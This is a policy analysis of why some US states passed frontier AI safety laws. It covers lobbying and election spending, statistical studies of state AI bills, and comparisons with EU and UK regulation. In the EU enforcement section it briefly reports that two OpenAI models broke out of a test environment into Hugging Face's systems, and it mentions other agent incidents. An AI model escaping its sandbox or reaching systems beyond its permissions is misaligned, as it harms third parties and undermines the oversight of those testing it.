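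OpenAI's change looks less abrupt given its earlier arguments. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that an OpenAI representative warned in April of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" but accepted that state laws could work if they helped align state and federal rules. SB 315 largely matched the laws of California and New York, so it added little to the patchwork. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that OpenAI now calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws serve as a national standard until Congress writes one. A less flattering explanation, which may also be true, is that OpenAI had little to lose by endorsing a law that mostly enforced what large developers were already doing.

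Much of the rest of the industry continued to oppose SB 315. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. The groups argued that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards for the audits the bill requires. The center replies that the audit duty begins only in 2028, which leaves time to develop them.

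The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously anyway. One explanation is that two of the companies the law was written for had endorsed it, which made it hard for the trade groups to argue that it was unworkable. But companies also endorse bills they expect to pass, because supporters get more say over the wording. OpenAI's endorsement may have helped cause the unanimous vote, or OpenAI may have endorsed the bill because it expected the bill to pass.

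### Spending in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would make the laws. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the November midterms.

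Most AI super PAC spending came from two rival networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Estimates of the total differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts it at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses another tracker's total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation.

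| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked non-profit |
| Spending on Alex Bores in the New York primary | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |
| Competitive races in November | Lost all three it entered | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

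Andreessen and Horowitz are venture capitalists, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. So money from OpenAI's leadership was helping a network opposed to state AI laws in the same months that OpenAI endorsed one. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections.

The biggest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. The network's opposition to him fits the aim, described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), of blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Bores lost the June primary, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. These two results give state legislators little warning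 against sponsoring a frontier bill in 2027.

The general election is even harder to interpret. Leading the Future's best-known defeat was in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other matters, such as the cost of living. Their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, favours regulation and had reason to claim a victory,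 yet they consider AI's influence on the congressional results unclear.

These results cannot explain the frontier laws, because California, New York and Illinois had all passed theirs before the June primary. The threat of spending came earlier, when Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, a month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. That threat may have weakened the laws or discouraged legislators elsewhere, but it did not prevent any of the three.

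Money aimed at state legislators matters more directly for state laws. Meta committed $65 million to state elections, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. It began in Texas, where it is building three data centres, and in Illinois, where it got involved in at least four state legislative races. A Meta executive told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened investment in AI. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that by August super PACs on both sides were spending in state elections.

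Illinois gives little sign that such money changed votes on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports mixed results for technology-backed groups in the state's March primaries for the US House. State representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported regulating both AI and cryptocurrency, won although a cryptocurrency super PAC spent nearly $2.5 million against him. Two months later, nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315.

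### Where a campaign group takes its bill

A group that wants frontier models regulated has a small staff and a limited budget, and it can ask for much the same law in any state. It would do best to choose a state based on how likely the bill is to pass and how much difference it would make if it did, and that state need not be the one where the danger is greatest.

Suppose a group can run only one campaign and expects a 40 per cent chance of success in Illinois, which has nearly 13 million people, and an 80 per cent chance in Rhode Island, which has about 1.1 million. Multiplying chance by population gives about five million for Illinois and under one million for Rhode Island, so Illinois is the better choice despite the lower chance of success. Population is only a rough measure of a law's effect, but a developer would find it harder to abandon a large market than a small one.

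This reasoning would lead campaigners to large states with sympathetic majorities, such as California, New York and Illinois. It would also explain why Massachusetts and Washington came later or not at all. But no campaign group has published its reasons for choosing a state, so this is an inference from where the laws passed. Legislators may also have influenced the choice. Wiener brought a second frontier bill within months of losing the first, and a group will go where it already has a determined sponsor.

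If campaigners do choose this way, where frontier laws pass is weak evidence of where people are in danger. The campaigners may be responding to a real risk, and may have judged it correctly, but it is a risk to the whole country or the whole world. They lobby in Sacramento or Springfield because they can win there. A researcher who found that states with frontier laws had more AI companies or larger populations could easily mistake the campaigners' choice of state for local voters' concern.

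The same reasoning applies to states without a law. If nobody has run a serious campaign in Wyoming, its lack of a frontier AI law does not show that its legislators considered the risk and dismissed it. To distinguish states that rejected a law from states where nobody pushed for one, researchers would need to know where groups lobbied and lost as well as where they won. Lobbying records could supply some of this information.

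### Whether campaigns work through capacity

Defenders of the capacity view can reply that a campaign needs a legislature with time for hearings and negotiation, as Illinois had. If so, campaigners would favour professional legislatures partly for their capacity, which would be one of the reasons a campaign succeeds.

Idaho complicates the reply because its legislature is one of the less professional, yet it was the first to regulate pretrial software by statute. The bail industry did much of the drafting and persuading that staff might otherwise have done. Interest groups can make up for a lack of staff, at least on a narrow subject where one industry knows what it wants and few people object. A legislature probably needs more capacity of its own to pass an audit requirement that several trade associations oppose.

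Capacity may also depend on politics. If Republican legislators are less willing to pay for expertise in AI, as they were in the survey, then party control could affect both whether a state has AI experts and whether it passes AI laws.

Massachusetts is a difficult case for both views. It has a professional legislature, and Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, but its copy of California's bill has not become law. Campaigners might have found the state less attractive because its market is smaller, but a sympathetic legislature with that much staff and time should not have needed much persuading.

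## What the statistical studies of state AI bills show

Massachusetts, Ohio and Virginia each provide evidence against at least one of the explanations, but any single state may be an exception. Regression should give stronger evidence, because it uses many states and years and estimates how much one trait matters when the others are equal. At least six research projects have applied regression or another formal method to state AI bills. Their results differ on whether a professional legislature helps, whether a large economy helps, and whether states follow their neighbours.

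### AI bills before ChatGPT

The most detailed results are in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). The bills in the study came from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which listed 181 AI bills for 2018 to 2022. States enacted 27 of them, far fewer than they now pass in a single year.

Many of the early laws required little of companies. Utah's SB 96 set up a partnership between universities and businesses to work on AI, and New Jersey told its labour commissioner to study AI's effect on economic growth.

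Parinandi and colleagues used event history analysis, which follows each state year by year until it adopts a policy. In one version they dropped a state from the data after its first AI law, and in another they kept it in and counted any later laws. They also modelled whether a state introduced an AI bill in a given year, and how far its bills got, on a scale from 0 (no bill) to 4 (the governor's approval). Each model had at least fifteen predictors, including the Squire score, party control, unemployment and whether a neighbouring state already had an AI law.

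The table gives some of the results as log-odds coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. As a rough guide, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Predictor | First AI law | Any AI law | Introducing a bill | How far bills got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative professionalism | 3.45 (4.53) | 0.47 (3.27) | 5.58 (3.41) | −2.117 (1.181) |
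| State's share of the US economy | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.21 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.12) | 0.322 (0.097) |
| Democratic control of state government | 2.19 (1.23) | 1.79 (0.94) | 0.02 (0.79) | 0.834 (0.439) |
| AI law in a neighbouring state | 0.86 (0.94) | −0.20 (0.74) | 0.14 (0.51) | −0.494 (0.551) |
| Unemployment rate | −1.04 (0.51) | −0.93 (0.42) | −0.41 (0.15) | −0.387 (0.148) |

Professionalism had no clear effect on whether a state introduced or passed an AI bill, but this does not show that it had no effect. California's Squire score is 0.67 higher than New Hampshire's. Multiplying that difference by the first column's coefficient of 3.45 gives a 2.3 increase in the log odds. The best estimate is therefore that a legislature like California's had ten times the odds of one like New Hampshire's of passing a first AI law in a given year, other things being equal. But this estimate is very imprecise,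 because the model estimates fifteen effects from only 27 laws. The 95 per cent range runs from about a fortieth of New Hampshire's odds to nearly 4,000 times them.

The last column, from Parinandi and colleagues' supplement, is the only one in which professionalism comes close to significance, and the sign is negative. By the same arithmetic, the odds of a bill getting further were about a quarter as high in a legislature like California's as in one like New Hampshire's. This again assumes that the two states are equal in everything else, including the size of their economies, but no state has California's economy and New Hampshire's legislature. Texas comes closest, and a few states like it probably have a lot of influence on the estimate.

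A state's economic size predicted the progress of its bills much more clearly. For each extra unit in a state's share of the US economy, presumably one percentage point, the odds that its bills would get further were about 38 per cent higher. Having a neighbour with an AI law made no clear difference in any model, and the estimate changed sign between models.

Parinandi and colleagues put more weight on the economic cycle. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, perhaps because legislators worried about seeming to promote a technology that replaces workers. The inflation result is weak evidence because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. It therefore has only about half a dozen separate values and cannot explain why one state acted and another didn't. The unemployment result may partly reflect 2020,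 when the pandemic raised unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short.

States under Democratic control were more likely to pass a first AI law, though the estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Party differences were clearer in individual votes on consumer protection bills. Parinandi and colleagues analysed 3,003 votes by legislators on AI bills and found that the predicted chance of a yes vote on consumer protection was 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican. On other AI bills, most of them about economic development, the parties did not clearly differ.

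Even that result comes from only twelve states, and California accounts for 12 of the 33 entries in the study's list of bills with votes. In most of the models, legislators were also more likely to support a consumer protection bill if they sat on the committee responsible for it. This finding concerns individual members and does not show that states with AI task forces pass more laws.

*Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Parinandi, says the research found that institutional capacity and party both shape where consumer protection and economic development policies appear. The 2024 estimates for professionalism don't support the claim about capacity, so the summary may draw on later work.

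### Combinations of traits

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) applies qualitative comparative analysis to 385 bills from Brookings' tracker. Whereas regression estimates the separate effect of each trait, this method looks for combinations of traits that go with an outcome, and it allows several combinations to lead to the same outcome.

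In the common version of the method, the researcher first scores each state from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a category such as "young population" or "leans Democratic". A state's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores on the parts. A state that scores 0.8 for leaning Democratic and 0.6 for being young therefore scores 0.6 for being both. The researcher then simplifies the combinations by dropping any trait whose presence or absence makes no difference. Coverage measures how much of the outcome a combination accounts for:

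coverage = sum of min(*x*, *y*) / sum of *y*,

where *x* is a state's score for the combination, *y* is its score for the outcome, and both sums run over all the states. A high coverage means that most states with the outcome have the combination. It does not mean that most states with the combination have the outcome. The method has another measure for that, consistency, which divides by the sum of *x* instead.

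Denford and colleagues found two combinations of state characteristics associated with introducing many AI bills. The first was a younger population in a state that leans Democratic, and the second was high income per person with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington have both combinations. Massachusetts has only the second.

They found three sets of conditions under which states introduced few bills: an electorate that leans Republican, an older population with a lower income, and an older population with a Republican governor. Pennsylvania is in the older, lower-income group, along with Michigan and Wisconsin. Every state had introduced at least one bill.

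Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and institutions to act, while others could act but don't want to for ideological reasons. That would make both the capacity view and the political view partly right.

The study measured age, income, poverty and party, but not legislative capacity. It treated high income as a sign of capacity, yet its high-income states include New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature in the country. New Hampshire's residents could pay for a well-staffed legislature but have chosen not to.

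Their second study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), followed 386 bills up to 20 October 2025. It added measures of the local business environment and of "human capital", which combines education, patents, science degrees and technology jobs. It still had no measure of legislative professionalism.

Richer states and states with better-educated workforces had more failed AI bills and a higher rate of failure. Denford and colleagues suggest that these states introduce more bills, and more ambitious ones, so more of them meet opposition or stall. States with stronger business environments had fewer failures.

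Low human capital also went with bills not passing. This is consistent with the other results because AI bills in states with little technical expertise tended to stay pending, neither passed nor rejected. Denford and colleagues think that legislators there lacked people to help them refine a bill, which is a version of the capacity view, but they did not test this interpretation.

Legislative calendars could produce some of the same pattern. A bill without a vote by October is still active in a state that carries bills over to the next year, but has failed in a state that ended its session in the spring and has no carryover. Differences between failed and active bills therefore partly reflect differences in states' session rules.

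Pass rates also vary by type of bill. Of the 114 bills on what Denford and colleagues call responsible governance, states had passed 44, or 38.6 per cent. These were mostly proposals to build institutions, which attract little opposition. States had passed 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency and trust, and a smaller share of bills protecting individuals. So a state could have a high pass rate because its legislature is capable, or because it mostly considered bills that were easy to pass.

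### Larger sets of bills

*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025) gives the capacity view its best direct support from AI bills. This doctoral dissertation uses logistic regression to estimate which factors were associated with passage among more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors, or if their state had greater institutional capacity or a larger share of people working in technology. They were less likely to pass in states with larger economies or better-educated populations. Kim suggests that bills in large, educated states face more interest groups and stricter procedures.

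A bill was significantly more likely to pass if its sponsor belonged to the party that held both the legislature and the governorship. This helps explain why a Republican sponsor in Texas and a Democratic one in New York can both succeed, and it fits the finding that chatbot laws passed under both Republican and Democratic majorities.

Kim also compared the bills' wording and found that most repetition was within states, where legislators reintroduced the previous year's bills or filed the same text in both chambers. Bills from different states sometimes used similar language, but direct reuse across states and sessions was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on a similar collection of bills, likewise found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions.

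The wholesale copying among the frontier laws is therefore unusual. Kim's dissertation could not cover it, because Kim finished in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. But the dissertation's findings are a reason not to treat the frontier laws as typical of how AI policy spreads, or assume that a state with few staff will borrow another state's AI law.

*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), a study of how states handle AI security in their own operations, also supports the capacity view. It found that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drove adoption, while geographic closeness did not. It used a dyadic model, which analyzes pairs of states and usually measures whether one state's policy moves towards the other's. Researchers can use this to test whether states copy those that are near, rich or similar to them. However, security rules for government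 agencies differ greatly from duties on frontier developers, and may depend more on administrators than on legislators.

*How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*, from UC Davis, covers 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. Its preliminary results show that a state was significantly more likely to enact AI legislation if its neighbours had done so. The researchers liken this to keeping up with the Joneses, but similarities between neighbouring states may partly explain it.

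The largest study is Khan, Akengin and colleagues' *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (2026), with 1,419 bills from all fifty states between 2017 and 2026. They used a hurdle model, which splits a bill's chance of becoming law into two steps:

chance of enactment = chance of a floor vote × chance of enactment after a floor vote.

Estimating the steps separately is useful because different factors may matter at each. Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while bipartisan agreement was decisive for enactment.

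The committee result could reflect either capacity or politics. Specialist members may find faults in a bill and need time to fix them, but leaders also send bills to committees to keep them from passing. The result on agreement between parties fits Illinois's SB 315, which had support from both parties.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Outcome | Legislative capacity | Wealth or economic size | Neighbouring states |
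|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | Whether a state passes an AI law | No clear effect | Larger economy, more likely | No clear effect |
| Denford and colleagues, first study | Number of bills introduced | Not measured | Richer, more bills | Not measured |
| Denford and colleagues, second study | Whether bills pass, fail or stay active | Not measured | Richer, more failures | Not measured |
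| Kim | Whether a bill passes | Positive | Larger economy, less likely | Little copying between states |
| *Regulating AI in State Governments* | Adoption of AI security policy | Positive | Positive | No effect |
| UC Davis | Whether a state enacts AI legislation | No result yet | No result yet | Positive |

The sharpest disagreement in the table, about economic size, is probably only apparent, because Parinandi and colleagues studied states while Kim studied bills. Suppose a large state introduces 100 AI bills and passes five, and a small state introduces ten and passes two. The large state has passed more laws, but a bill in the small state was four times as likely to pass. A large economy can therefore make a state more likely to have an AI law while making each of its bills less likely to pass.

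Totals compiled at UC Davis show the same thing. New York, New Jersey and California introduced the most AI bills, but Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most, with 43 between them. California was not among the top ten states for bills passed.

That last result is surprising because MultiState's broader count of major actions on AI puts California far ahead of Texas. The UC Davis team started with about 1,500 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures and removed nearly 400 that it judged unrelated to AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), using a database from Vanderbilt University, counted 219 AI laws in 2025 by August, well above MultiState's 145 for the whole year. Trackers differ on whether California ranks first or outside the top ten, so a regression result based on one tracker's list may not hold on another's.

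The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different periods. In 2019 an AI law often created a study commission, and by 2025 it was more likely to restrict deepfakes. Over the years that Parinandi and colleagues covered, votes on AI went from less partisan than other votes to more partisan. An average over 2018 to 2022 therefore reflects different politics from an average over 2017 to 2025.

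Another problem would remain even if everyone used the same bills. Professionalism, economic size and party control overlap, and a regression can separate them only by using states that have some of these traits and lack others. There are few such states. In an ordinary linear regression, the standard error of one predictor's effect grows in proportion to

1 / √(1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. If economic size, party, education and the rest account for three-quarters of the differences in professionalism, its standard error doubles. Collecting more bills helps less than one might hope, because there are still only fifty legislatures.

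### Studying a policy that is still spreading

Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, give a further reason for caution. They studied 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. For each policy, they ran an event history analysis on the early adoptions as if the later ones were still unknown, then ran it again with each later year in which more states adopted, until the end of the data.

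The estimated effect of neighbouring adoptions changed substantially, sometimes from positive to negative, while fewer than about twenty states had adopted a policy. The estimates then stabilised, but their statistical significance often kept changing. For laws raising the penalties for shoplifting, the effect was significant in the second round of analysis but lost significance as more states acted. The effect was significant in at least one round for only 22 of the 83 policies.

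An early study by Hannah and Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states. When they repeated the analysis with more adoptions, that pattern disappeared.

Part of the reason is that early and late adopters differ. The first states to try a policy tend to have more resources and wider contacts, whereas later ones often have fewer resources and act only once the policy looks normal. A study that stops early measures what distinguishes the first states. Even if capacity predicts the first few frontier laws, it might predict the next twenty poorly.

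Mallinson and Jansa cite Parinandi and colleagues' work as an example of research on a policy that is still spreading. They ask researchers to say how far a policy has spread and to avoid general conclusions about what drives its spread. They don't object to early studies or set a minimum number of adoptions. Frontier laws have three adoptions, far fewer than the number at which estimates began to stabilize.

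It is also unclear which states should count as potential adopters. Standard event history models assume that every state will eventually adopt. Mallinson and Jansa discuss "cure" models, which instead estimate the chance that a state never will. These would suit frontier laws better, since a state may reasonably decide that three others have already dealt with the problem. But they work best once adoptions have levelled off, and nobody knows whether adoptions of frontier laws have.

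### What the studies leave out

None of these studies measures exposure to catastrophic risk. The closest measures are Kim's figure for technology employment and the human capital score that Denford and colleagues used. Both would be high in a state with many AI researchers, but also in one with many people who write accounting software. Even a perfect count of AI researchers would not distinguish expertise from lobbying power or danger.

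Adding a measure of exposure to AI risks would be difficult because different measures identify different states as the most exposed. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the one that correlated with legislation would learn very little.

The studies also don't analyse frontier bills separately. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media use "AI legislation" for subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The regressions similarly group different subjects together. Frontier bills are such a small share of the total that even a very strong effect on them would barely change an estimate for all AI bills.

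### How much three frontier laws can show

With so few frontier laws, the simplest test is to ask how often chance alone would produce the pattern. If *k* of the fifty states have some trait, the chance that three states picked at random all have it is

*k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) / (50 × 49 × 48).

The three states with frontier AI laws all have legislatures among the ten most professional on Squire's index. The probability that three states chosen at random would all come from that group is 0.6 per cent (120 of 19,600 possible combinations).

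The other explanations, economic size and Democratic control, also fit the three states. All three are among the five largest state economies (California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois) and among the sixteen states that had Democratic trifectas in 2026.

| Trait shared by all three states | States with the trait | Chance if three states decided independently | If two did | If only one did |
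|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most professional legislatures | 10 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 20% |
| Five largest economies | 5 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Democratic trifecta | 16 | 2.9% | 9.8% | 32% |

The calculation in the third column compares each trait with pure chance, not with the other traits, so it can't show that economic size is the best explanation. The number for economic size is the smallest mainly because its group is the smallest. Every trait does much better than chance, as one would expect when the same few states have all of them.

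The last two columns allow for copying. If California's law was the only independent decision, the test is how likely one state picked at random is to have the trait, and none of the results is surprising. The truth is somewhere between that case and full independence, because a state can borrow California's wording and still decide for itself to legislate.

The cut-offs are also suspicious, because Illinois is the last state in both the "top ten" and the "top five". If the cut-off were the five most professional legislatures, only two of the three states would qualify, and three states picked at random would match or beat that result 2.3 per cent of the time.

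Adding up the three states' ranks avoids the need to choose a cut-off. For professionalism the sum is 1 + 3 + 10 = 14, and only 41 of the 19,600 groups of three states (0.2 per cent) have a sum of 14 or less. For economic size the sum is 9, and only seven groups have a sum of 9 or less. The choice of cut-off therefore matters little here. Copying and the freedom to pick a trait after seeing which states acted are bigger problems.

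With that freedom, someone who already knows the answer can usually find two traits that single out any three states. For example, only three states in 2026 had both a Democratic trifecta and one of the five largest economies, and they are the three with frontier laws. The chance of picking exactly those three at random is one in 19,600, and qualitative comparative analysis would give the combination perfect scores for coverage and consistency. Even so, the combination is credible only if it predicts the next frontier law.

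### States that could separate the explanations

The explanations can best be tested against each other in states where their predictions differ. More laws from large Democratic states with professional legislatures would hardly help, because every explanation predicts them.

Pennsylvania would help distinguish the effect of capacity from that of party. Langehennig places its legislature among the four most professional, and its economy is the sixth largest of any state, just behind Illinois's, but the parties shared power there in 2026. If Pennsylvania passed a frontier law while control was still divided, that would favour capacity or economic size over party as the explanation. If it continues not to pass one, that would support the political explanation, although the state's low number of AI bills in the Brookings data suggests that its legislators may not have been very interested in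 AI to begin with.

Texas has the second-largest state economy, many data centres and one of the seven large developers, but its legislature ranks only 27th and Republicans control the state. A Texas frontier law would therefore be evidence against both the capacity view and the party view. If the legislature passes no such law in its 2027 session, that will be harder to interpret, because federal pressure against state AI laws gives Republican legislators another reason not to pass one.

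Massachusetts and Washington are most useful when compared with each other. Democrats controlled both states in 2026 and both introduce many AI bills, so party control and general interest in AI are about the same. Massachusetts has one of the country's most professional legislatures but none of the large developers, while Washington has Microsoft and Amazon. Capacity looks more important than hosting the industry if Massachusetts acts first, and less important if Washington does. If neither acts over the next few years, market size may matter more than either, since both states have much smaller populations than Illinois.

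The timing of a law alone would not settle any of these cases, because campaigners' choice of where to lobby could produce the same order.

States where party control changes offer a cleaner comparison, because a legislature's staff, the local economy and the number of data centres change little in a single year. If a frontier law soon follows the change in control, party is the likely cause. In Virginia, for example, Democrats held the legislature and took over the governorship in January 2026, but they passed no frontier law in that year's session.

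## Whether the pattern holds between countries

Every US state legislature scores below Congress on the Squire index. If capacity were enough to produce a frontier law, Congress should have passed one before any state did, but it still has not. Governments elsewhere provide a further check on the three views, because American party politics matters less to them and most of them decided whether to act without California's text to draw on.

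Of the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea, Japan and the US federal government, only the EU and South Korea have clearly written duties for frontier developers into binding law. Neither hosts any of the companies that build the strongest models.

### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is best known for its rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and that chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

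According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold as technology improves. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they train a large model, so the notice may arrive before the model exists.

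California's threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it would not be a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. The EU also sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that trained such a model would have the same basic duties as Google.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four duties. A provider must:

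- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The second duty goes further than California's SB 53 because the Commission can judge whether the provider has done enough, not just whether it followed its own framework.

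Most providers show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code fills in what the Act leaves vague. For example, it specifies "without undue delay" as deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it meets the same duties in another way.

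The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company may therefore avoid some of the Act's duties for its strongest model while it keeps that model in the laboratory. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

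Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to test them, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

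The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. The Commission can also take a model off the European market. After several incidents with OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), its spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

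The EU amended the Act a week before these powers began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says the amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the systemic-risk duties. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include most of the best-known chatbots.

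The EU AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit's staff at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two numbers may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. The office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists and the appointment of Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser.

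The European Commission has so far used its milder powers. It prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and says that in this respect "nothing changes in August". On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, found the office's approach before August "very cooperative".

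Critics want the EU to move faster. In July two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The same article reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be its contact for market supervision. National bodies do not supervise frontier models, but the delay shows that a law can be in place well before the staff needed to apply it.

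### Writing laws and testing models

The UK has the opposite arrangement. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the newest models from the leading companies, and other governments treat it as an example for their own institutes. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the UK a global leader in AI security research but finds that it has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The institute is not a regulator. It gets access to a model before release only if the company agrees, and it cannot stop a release it considers dangerous.

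The committee lists ten gaps in UK law, including no power to demand access to models, no duty to report incidents, no power to halt a release and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. The EU's Act deals with several of these, as do the American frontier laws, although none of the American laws lets a state halt a release.

The UK is a difficult case for all three views. Parliament has plenty of lawyers, staff and time, and the government has better technical advice than almost any other, so the capacity view predicts a law. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London, so the version of the exposure view based on where companies build models predicts one too. The political view also predicts a law, because Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and Labour then won a large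 majority.

Disagreement inside the government may be part of the answer. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The institute's success may also have made a law seem less urgent, or riskier, since the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill and the government might hesitate to strain it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. If this second explanation is right, technical capacity can partly replace legislation.

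The agent incidents of 2026 pushed the British government towards acting. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers "do not release the system" if they could not control the risks, but the government has no power to enforce this request. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Even on that reading, the clause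 lets ministers make rules later and does not yet place duties on developers.

The US federal government similarly tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has far more legal power over those developers than the UK government does, since nearly all the leading Western ones are American, but it has not passed a law on frontier AI.

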